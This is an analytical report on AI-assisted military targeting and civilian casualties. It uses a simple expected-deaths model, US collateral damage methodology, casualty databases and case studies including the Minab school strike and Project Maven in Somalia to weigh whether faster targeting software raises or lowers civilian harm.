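On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving official, so the commission did not hear the Pentagon defend its review process.

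Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, earlier that year had already made the subject urgent.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) argues that AI lets armies attack at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that an army which chooses to shorten the time for checking can't use the lack of time as an excuse. It also argues that decision-support software can weaken the human judgment it is supposed to assist, because people tend to defer to the software (automation bias) and can't see how it reached its answer. The experiments with faces and robots support the claim about judgment,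 though they were done in laboratories. The claim about speed follows largely from arithmetic, because reviewers have less time for each target if software finds targets faster than the army adds reviewers.

Some critics want more than better human review. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* objects to the use of AI to speed up warfare, which its signatories say creates new risks for accountability.

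People outside the hearing made the case for the software. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula told the same outlet that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions leading to a strike. In May, Lee (2026) had reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that top defence officials were pressing on despite complaints from some Democratic lawmakers that the military was ignoring guardrails.

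Deptula's distinction is clear in principle, and most of the critics would accept it, but they doubt that it holds in practice, because an officer who approves nearly everything the software proposes has formal control but little influence on who dies. US policy doesn't settle the matter. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems, and they trace the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that such systems leave people in charge. The Pentagon could test that presumption with figures it should be able to collect: how many proposed targets its reviewers reject, how long they spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch.

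## How a wrong identification kills civilians in a dense city

Strikes kill civilians in two ways. The attacker may misidentify the target, or may identify it correctly but also kill people nearby. In the second case, the attacker may not know those people are there, or may know and accept their deaths. So removing every civilian from a target list doesn't protect a family living next door to a correctly identified target.

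### The expected number of deaths

A simple formula keeps the two routes apart:

deaths = strikes × [share wrong × (1 + bystanders killed) + share right × bystanders killed]

The 1 in the formula is the civilian mistaken for a fighter. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes, 10% of the targets are the wrong people, and each strike kills five bystanders. The 10% comes from the Israeli army's check of Lavender, but the other inputs are invented, so the results only illustrate the formula and do not estimate deaths in any war. The 100 strikes on wrong people kill six civilians each, 600 in total. The 900 strikes on real fighters kill five each, 4,500 in total.

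| Strikes | Share wrong | Bystanders killed per strike | Deaths from wrong targets | Deaths around right targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 600 | 4,500 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | 300 | 4,750 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 5,200 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20 | 2,100 | 18,000 | 20,100 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 5 | 3,000 | 22,500 | 25,500 |
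| 5,000 | 5% | 5 | 1,500 | 23,750 | 25,250 |

Because the two shares add up to one, the formula simplifies to strikes × (share wrong + bystanders killed per strike). With five bystanders killed per strike, the error rate has little effect on the total. If the army still carries out 1,000 strikes, halving the error rate saves only 50 civilians, because 50 strikes hit fighters' homes instead of civilians' homes but still kill the neighbours. Cancelling those 50 strikes would save 300.

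Misidentification causes a larger share of civilian deaths when strikes kill fewer bystanders. If planners choose strikes expected to kill one bystander in every 20 strikes, and 10% of strikes hit a misidentified target, those mistaken strikes account for 70% of civilian deaths. This may explain why the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US military's instruction on forecasting harm to civilians, says in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The footnote may also leave out deaths that commanders expected and accepted, which would raise the share attributed to misidentification.

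The formula assumes that the target is always there. If he has gone out, the strike kills his neighbours but not him. The formula also assumes that a strike kills the same number of bystanders whether the target is a fighter or a misidentified civilian, but a fighter may have sent his family away or be hiding in a crowded block.

### What sets the number of bystanders

A larger bomb reaches more people, and doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number. At Gaza's average pre-war density of 6,300 people per square kilometre, about eight people are within a 20-metre radius and about 32 within a 40-metre radius. Supply also affects the choice of bomb. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a study of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, describes a strike in Mosul that used larger munitions than necessary because the military wanted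 to save its less destructive weapons for later.

People outdoors die mainly from fragments and debris, and people indoors mainly from blunt injuries when the building collapses. A delayed fuse lets the bomb explode inside the target building or underground, where the building or ground absorbs most of the fragments and protects people in the street. A bomb that explodes in the air sprays more fragments over anyone outside but does less damage to buildings, so the delayed fuse is probably worse for a family on the floor below the target.

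Explosives or fuel stored nearby can also go off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude such secondary explosions from the estimate because nobody can predict them consistently. Yet Hathaway and Khan cite a New York Times finding that these explosions accounted for nearly a third of the civilian casualties the US military acknowledged in that air campaign.

Striking at night protects people who work or shop at the target, but it endangers residents, who are at home then. Before one strike in Mosul in 2016, surveillance showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site. The military classified them as passing through and chose to bomb at night to spare them, although one person involved in the planning thought they lived there. The military later concluded that reports of ten children's deaths were credible.

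Displacement also crowds people into fewer homes. *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study of the first weeks of the Gaza war by Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian casualties, found that extended families typically gathered in the home or block they thought safest. When a strike killed a civilian alongside relatives, it killed 14 family members on average, compared with eight in the ten-day campaign of May 2021. Crowding could explain the increase, but so could heavier bombs or looser targeting rules.

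### Why a camera over the roof can't count people

Drone cameras, including thermal ones, can't see through a roof, so an analyst can only count people going in and out. That count gives the number inside only if the analyst knows how many were there at the start, and people under bombardment may not come out for days.

A short observation can miss civilians who are indoors. Suppose ten people live in a house and each spends half an hour outside during 12 hours of daylight. If they go out at unrelated times, an observer who glances at the house at a random moment will see nobody outside 65% of the time. If they all go out together, the figure rises to 96%. Hathaway and Khan report that the US military often relied on a few seconds of scanning to decide that no civilians were present. The coalition and its partners had told residents to shelter at home in some of the neighbourhoods that the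 military scanned.

Footage of a strike can show that a bomb hit the intended building without showing who was in it. The Israeli military released more than 600 clips of its own strikes in the first month of the war to show how precise they were. Airwars matched some of the clips to 17 incidents that killed at least 448 civilians.

### How planners estimate the deaths

The US method for estimating collateral damage has five levels. At each of the first four, planners check whether any civilians or protected buildings lie within the weapon's hazard radius. Each level refines the analysis and usually restricts the weapon further. If nobody is inside the radius, the estimate is "low" and the planners stop there. A low estimate still leaves some risk, because at the first three levels the radius is set where the chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open falls below 10%.

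Only the fifth level estimates casualties:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The density comes from a table for the region, with separate figures for homes, schools, shops and so on, by day and by night. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is.

In a hypothetical case, fighters use part of a four-storey block with 8,000 square feet of floor space, and families live in the rest. The table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day. The factor for a building with both military and civilian uses is 1, so the estimate for the block is 24 casualties at night and 12 by day. Half of a similar block next door lies in the outer part of the radius, where the factor is 0.25, which adds three at night and 1.5 by day. The totals, rounded up, are 27 and 14. If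 the rules set a cut-off of 20, planners mark the strike "day attack only". (A strike above the cut-off at all hours can still go ahead, but the defence secretary or the president has to approve it unless they have delegated that power.)

If displaced relatives tripled the number of people in both blocks and nobody updated the table, the estimate for a daytime strike would still be 14, although the same method would give 41 with the right numbers. The arithmetic would be correct, but the strike would be within the limit only because the numbers were out of date.

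The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders replace the table's figures with current intelligence, but warn against presenting the result as a precise casualty count. If analysts have no imagery less than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk. In a city under siege, most of the population can move in far less time, and even yesterday's image of a roof shows little about who is under it. The method also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passing drivers.

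In 2015, a strike on a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed as many as 70 civilians. Planners had expected no civilian deaths. The military hadn't known that displaced people were living around the industrial district, and the bombs set off a huge secondary explosion.

The Hawija records also show pressure to produce a low estimate. According to Hathaway and Khan, the US Air Force's chief of targets said his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable", which he described as standard practice in that war. Reworking can save lives if it leads to a smaller bomb. But if planners revise only the estimates that are too high to approve, the approved estimates will tend to be too low, even if the first drafts were right on average.

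Defense Daily, a US trade publication, quotes a proposal to recalibrate the casualty forecasting method in case it systematically underestimates casualties. Comparing forecasts with what happened would reveal such a bias, but would require reliable counts of the dead after strikes, from people on the ground as well as from drone footage. A Joint Chiefs of Staff training syllabus for August 2026 still lists the casualty worksheet among the course materials.

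### The statistical estimates used in Gaza

The Israeli military often relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching a particular building for long, according to a New York Times finding cited in Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. Just Security, a US law and policy site, compares this approach to the Allies' estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from a few captured tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. The true figure was 245, while intelligence reports had put it at 1,400.

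The comparison shows why an army might trust statistics over spies, but the tank estimate only needed to get a total right, while an estimate for a strike has to be right about one house. Suppose each house in a district had ten residents before the war, and phone data correctly shows that half of the population has left. A model that spreads the remaining people evenly puts five in each house, but half of the houses may be empty and the rest may still hold ten people each. An army that bombs homes when a tracked phone arrives will mostly hit occupied ones, so the model will count only half of the people in nearly every house the army hits, even though its total for the district is correct. If displaced relatives have moved in, the undercount will be larger.

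### The deaths an army was willing to accept

Commanders expected to kill some of the bystanders in the formula. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The previous limit was ten, according to *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an Arab Reform Initiative essay that draws on the same investigation.

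Country News adds that the military removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk in a day. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. The army tightened the rules from November 2023, and halved the number of civilians it could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets.

The Israeli army acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement. The army said that its means and methods had consistently followed the law and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*.

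A limit of 20 is a maximum, so it doesn't show that the average strike killed 20 people or that commanders expected it to. But the daily limit was the only reported rule that restrained the number of strikes as well as the deaths in each one. Without it, 100 strikes in a day could endanger 2,000 civilians and still comply with the rules. The limits also depend on estimates of how many people are in a building. If the model estimates ten people in a house with 30 inside, an officer with a limit of 20 can approve the strike in good faith.

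### What the casualty counts show

Action on Armed Violence (2026), a British research group, uses English-language media reports to count deaths and injuries from explosive weapons. It recorded 45,362 civilian casualties in 2025, including 17,614 deaths. In towns, cities and other populated areas, 96% of the people killed or injured were civilians, compared with 31% elsewhere.

The Explosive Weapons Monitor, a civil society research project, put civilian deaths that year at more than 22,600, about 28% higher. Its count comes from ACLED, a database of conflict events, while Action on Armed Violence probably misses many deaths that only local media report. The Monitor attributes 56% of the deaths to Israeli forces. Ara's *Fewer attacks but more deaths*, citing Action on Armed Violence, puts Israel's share of civilian casualties at 35%, but that figure includes the injured.

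Neither source shows how often an attacker chose the wrong target. The 96% figure covers deliberate attacks on civilians, inaccurate shelling, misidentification, and strikes on real targets in crowded places. It may also be too high, because armed groups often hide their losses and reporters may mistake a dead fighter for a civilian. According to Ara, the deadliest incident of 2025 was a strike in Tehran aimed at Hossein Salami, the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who is unlikely to have been misidentified.

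Airwars had published 606 incidents of civilian harm in Gaza from 7 to 31 October 2023. At least 5,139 civilians died in 551 of them, an average of about nine per lethal incident. Its researchers collect local reports, social media posts and names of the dead, and map each incident. About 200 incidents from the period were still unpublished at the time of the analysis.

Nine civilian deaths is too high for the average strike, because Airwars records only incidents that harm civilians. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days. At a steady pace, it would have attacked about 10,700 in the 25 days Airwars covered, which gives roughly one recorded civilian death for every two targets. Many of those targets were presumably empty buildings, tunnels or launch sites. The formula requires the number of bystanders killed in a typical strike on an occupied home, which could be well above one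 half and may be above or below nine.

Airwars found 195 incidents in Gaza that killed at least ten civilians, compared with 46 in Iraq in March 2017, the deadliest month it had previously recorded. The Gaza incidents killed fewer civilians on average, 20 each compared with 29 in Iraq, so Gaza's much higher toll came from the number of such incidents.

In 26 of the Gaza incidents, Airwars found public evidence that at least one militant had also died. These incidents killed at least 522 civilians, about 20 per incident, and between 32 and 60 militants. That average is a poor estimate for strikes on fighters in general, since large strikes attract more documentation and 26 is a small sample.

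Some of the other 580 incidents may have hit the wrong people, but in others the target may have been a tunnel, a fighter who had left, or a fighter whose death nobody announced. Airwars treats a dead person as a civilian unless it finds evidence otherwise, and it does not record strikes that killed only militants. Its data is good evidence of how many civilians died, and when and where, but only the army's target files could show whom the army meant to hit.

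### Does faster targeting raise the toll?

Critics of targeting software argue that it increases harm even if it makes fewer mistakes. With five bystanders killed per strike, if software halves the error rate from 10% to 5% but lets an army strike 5,000 homes instead of 1,000, civilian deaths in the formula rise from 5,100 to 25,250. A 2% increase in strikes would cancel out the benefit of eliminating a 10% error rate.

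This assumes that a shortage of targets was holding the army back. The Arab Reform Initiative reports that Israel's tools produced as many targets in a month as people had previously produced in a year. But an army can also run short of bombs or aircraft. If it has 12,000 targets and only 1,000 bombs, it could pick the homes with the fewest people in them. If each strike killed two bystanders instead of five, deaths would fall from 5,100 to 2,100. In Gaza, one officer's account suggests that bombs were sometimes scarcer than targets. But an army using its long list to avoid crowded homes would have had little reason to double the number of civilians it could endanger.

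Whether better software reduces civilian deaths also depends on the army's goal. An army that wants to kill 900 fighters and then stop needs 1,000 strikes at a 10% error rate and about 947 at 5%, so civilian deaths fall from 5,100 to about 4,800. If the army keeps striking for as long as it has names, software that is both more accurate and faster raises the total, even though fewer civilians die for each fighter killed (5.3 instead of 5.7). Gaza, where the army's list grew to tens of thousands of names, looks more like the second case, but nobody knows how much smaller the campaign would have been without the software.

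The claim therefore holds wherever faster targeting leads to more strikes and the number of bystanders per strike doesn't fall proportionally. But the Arab Reform Initiative goes too far in concluding that better accuracy will not reduce civilian harm. In the first example, cancelling every wrong strike would save 600 people, although 4,500 would still die.

### Injury, detention and flight

Action on Armed Violence recorded about 1.6 injured civilians for each one killed in 2025. At that ratio, the 5,100 deaths in the first example would mean about 8,000 injuries. The real ratio is probably higher, because news reports tend to leave out minor wounds, though it may be lower when a whole building collapses. Figures from the Explosive Weapons Monitor can't be used to check the ratio, because the Monitor estimates injuries from the number of deaths. Some of the injured die later for lack of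 treatment. The Monitor counted at least 1,272 incidents in 2025 in which explosive weapons damaged health facilities or ambulances, or killed health workers.

A family may lose its only earner to a wrongful detention or, like Abu Toha's, watch soldiers take a father away, but the detention usually has no bystanders in the formula's sense. Accuracy therefore matters far more at a checkpoint than in the bombing of homes. If soldiers detain 1,000 people and 10% are the wrong ones, halving the error rate cuts wrongful detentions from 100 to 50.

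Fear of detention can also keep people in areas that are being bombed. A man who thinks a camera may mistake him for a fighter, or that a neighbour has named him, may avoid the checkpoint on the road out, and his family may stay with him. No public count of such families exists, and it would be hard to separate this fear from other reasons for staying, such as illness, lack of transport or unwillingness to leave home.

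## What strike investigations show about misidentification

Casualty counts seldom show whom an attacker meant to hit. Investigators with access to target files, drone video or witnesses can sometimes find out, which lets them distinguish misidentification from strikes that hit the intended target but also killed people nearby. Most of the detailed cases involve US strikes, because few other armed forces publish anything about the civilians they kill. These cases also tend to involve unusually deadly strikes, so they are better evidence of how misidentification happens than of how often it happens.

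### Before targeting software

In 2010 Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which does research for the US military, and Sarah Sewall completed a study of civilian casualties for General David Petraeus. Van Roo, whose essay *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* argues for more AI in targeting, notes that the same causes kept recurring: misidentification, outdated intelligence, incomplete knowledge of daily life around a target, and poor collateral damage estimates. Van Roo attributes them to staff having too much work rather than to malice or carelessness. The causes overlap, since an outdated record can lead to misidentification, and the list doesn't show how many deaths each one caused.

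For a 2021 New York Times investigation of the air war in Iraq and Syria, Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties and visited dozens of strike sites. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the cases in the files, but at the sites she visited, it was a major factor in 17% of strikes and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

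Part of the gap between 4% and 17% may come from the military's reliance on its own intelligence. If officers still believe that a house was a fighters' base, they won't record a misidentification, whereas a visitor can ask the neighbours who lived there. But Khan did not choose the sites at random, so 17% isn't an estimate for the whole campaign. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The Joint Chiefs may define misidentification more broadly than Khan, who counted failures to notice civilians as a separate cause.

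If 17% of strikes caused a third of the casualties, they killed or injured more than twice as many civilians per strike as the rest. The expected-deaths formula uses the same number of bystanders for correctly and wrongly identified targets, but planners who mistake a family's house for a headquarters don't expect civilians inside and have less reason to choose a small bomb.

### Kabul, August 2021

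On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and there were intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Corolla. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so even if the warnings were accurate, nearly every car that matched them was harmless.

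Analysts followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. He stopped at a building they associated with Islamic State, gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers into the car. The analysts took the containers for explosives, but reporters later found that they held water. The analysts already suspected a bomb and read each of these innocent actions as evidence of one. The military at first cited a second explosion after the strike as proof that it had been right, but later judged that a propane tank had probably caused the blast.

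Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss. The attackers therefore made both kinds of error, mistaking an aid worker for a bomber and failing to notice the children around him.

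The analysts watched Ahmadi's car for eight hours, more than 1,400 times as long as the 20 seconds that officers described for checking a name from Lavender. The extra time did little good because the analysts spent it collecting more of the same ambiguous video. One of Ahmadi's stops was his employer's office, and finding out who worked there would have helped more than several more hours of watching the car.

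### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school was hit directly twice. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the first missile struck the lower floor, and after a brief interval the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next door. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had also hit 12 structures in the adjacent Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound.

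Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 in March. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168, most of them children. A CNN report carried by KEYT cites the same media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Later counts are lower. Amnesty International found that 156 people died, more than 120 of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites the same total from Minab's prosecutor, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The three totals are close, but the investigators may have used the same local lists.

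### A building with an old label

The missiles at Minab hit the building that planners had aimed at, but the planners were wrong about what it was because the US military had an old description of its use. In Belgrade, by contrast, NATO had the wrong building. No camera at Minab mistook a child for a fighter, and better face recognition or a sharper drone camera would have made no difference unless someone had used it to check the description of the building.

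The school stood on land that had once belonged to the naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and that nearby watchtowers had been removed. In 2019, an analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

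The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least two years after the fence went up, and should have shown the building cut off from the base. A fence alone doesn't prove that a building is a school, but it was a good reason to check again. The old label was therefore probably a bigger problem than the old imagery.

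Staff may also have received a later warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts instructing staff to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said senior officers had ignored the alerts for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

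### Maven's part in the strike

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of the investigation, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The sources said that some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. Petraeus, now retired, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

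In his summary of Bloomberg's findings, Erfan (2026) lists four contributing causes of the strike on an Iranian school: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. His headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the evidence allows because it mentions only AI.

The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and it could have misled a planner who used no AI. The building had already passed several human reviews. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven quickly turned that label into a recommendation and made staff more willing to accept it. Nobody can say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake, but it would have given the planners more time to look at the site. Experiments on reviewers make it plausible that some planners deferred to the system.

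The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Van Roo describes a more limited role, in which Claude helped analysts query the system and summarise intelligence but did not check what buildings were used for. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

If the school had been the only mistake among 1,000 targets, the list would have been 99.9% accurate. In an error rate, a school full of children and an empty shed each count as one mistake. It would make more sense to check a list of buildings by starting with the sites where a wrong label could kill the most people.

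The military also had fewer specialists to do such checking. In a broadcast carried by WHYY, Nick Schifrin cited a US official as saying that cuts had reduced the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties by 90% and the equivalent staff at the Middle East command by two-thirds. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike. A full team might also have missed the school, though recognising such sites was the sort of task it existed to do.

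### The UN findings and the unpublished inquiry

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. For its September report, which also covers that crackdown, the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos and analysis of weapon fragments. It concluded that the school "was the intended point of impact", and ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base.

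The investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the US had acted recklessly. The allegation is that the US aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, not that planners knew they were killing schoolchildren.

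The evidence for where the missiles landed is stronger than the evidence for why they landed there. The report cites civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely cause. The investigators had no access to the US target file, and Shalev reports that they wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

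The mission made the same finding about a second strike that day, in which missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility for this strike. The White House and the State Department rejected the whole report.

The Pentagon's own inquiry has moved slowly. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran for the school strike. By March, a preliminary US assessment had found the US at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said the investigation was "coming to an end".

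The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that Central Command received the findings in April and then asked for further review of the causes, which went back years. CNN's sources also said that commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an Associated Press reconstruction that found there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. In October, Bloomberg reported a plan to delay publication until after the US midterm elections, and late that month EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had announced no release date.

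The target file and Maven's logs could resolve most of the open questions, since they should show how old the record was, who saw which warnings, who dismissed them, how long the review took and whether anyone consulted another source. Until the Pentagon publishes them, the claim that users trusted Maven too much rests on anonymous sources, some of whom may prefer to blame the software or another office.

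### A car near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. That night, a farm labourer named Barakat and two friends were driving home through Barisha from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, reports that most US surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both of Barakat's friends were killed, and he lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

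On this account, which relies on Katrina Manson's book about Maven, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of the detector. The mistake was to infer that the people inside were a threat, and nothing in the account shows that the software labelled them hostile. But if nobody would otherwise have seen the vehicle, the software helped cause the attack even though it worked as designed.

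The US military rejected Barakat's claim and doesn't accept that this was a misidentification. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

### Strikes in Somalia after Maven's arrival

Maven also reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

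| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths occurred because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike for the other 19.

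The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153, but this could easily be chance. A difference that large would occur nearly three times in ten even if the underlying risk had not changed. The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be chance.

Maven is one possible cause, because it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived. It designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Even without Maven, these changes would have led to more strikes and probably more deaths per strike.

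The comparison is harder to interpret because the rules changed before December 2017, so some of the 64 earlier strikes took place under the looser rules. A monthly count could show whether the rise started with the rule change or with Maven, though the two came close together and the monthly numbers would be small.

Maven also reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, just after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, and civilian deaths from US-led strikes there then fell steeply. The same method would credit Maven with that fall, which would be absurd because the campaign was winding down. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed in Somalia, and his more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, is sound. But the data also provide no good evidence that AI increased harm.

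A convincing test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps the information needed for this comparison classified. Maven's accuracy in Somalia is also unknown. Developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models' very low scores in unfamiliar terrain may not apply to Somalia.

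The military's own figures can't establish how many civilians its strikes have harmed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of early 2020, US Africa Command accepted that its attacks in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International had attributed 14 civilian deaths to five strikes. The Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike, which The Intercept (2023) later published, found that the attackers had followed standard procedures. If so, stricter compliance would not have saved the woman and child, and the procedures themselves needed changing.

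Newer strikes will be even harder to assess. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### Did misidentification cause the deaths in Yemen?

In 2025 the US carried out more than 1,000 strikes in a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since accepted responsibility for 80 civilian deaths at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre.

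US Central Command intended to hit the Ras Isa port, announcing at the time that it had done so to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. More accurate identification would therefore not have changed the target. Most of the dead were port workers. The dispute is over whether the port was a lawful target and whether planners expected so many people there. Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime.

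The detention centre, which held African migrants, is a more likely case of misidentification, because an attacker would have had little reason to bomb it knowingly. But Airwars' account of the Pentagon report gives the toll without explaining why the centre was hit. Planners may have mistaken the building for a military site, or aimed at something beside it without knowing that the centre was full of people.

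The Pentagon acknowledged a third incident in Yemen, a strike on a house in Sanaa that killed five civilians. Airwars had identified the house as the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis. He survived, but local sources reported that at least three of his children died. If he was a fighter and the intended target, the military identified him correctly and still killed civilians.

Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, described killing 80 civilians in one strike as a "monumental mistake" that the US repeated in Iran. The death tolls are comparable, but the evidence suggests different failures. An up-to-date record could have saved the children in Minab, while saving the workers at Ras Isa would have required the US not to bomb the port, or to bomb it when they weren't there.

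Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the Yemen campaign. The two largest incidents account for about two-thirds of the deaths. Comparing death tolls over a single campaign would therefore be a poor test of targeting software, because one large incident could determine whether a new system looked excellent or terrible.

### The case for AI as a safeguard

Some people who study these errors draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more AI in targeting. Lewis made a case for this in the CNA paper *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. If overloaded analysts miss civilians or rely on old files, software that quickly searches large amounts of information could help.

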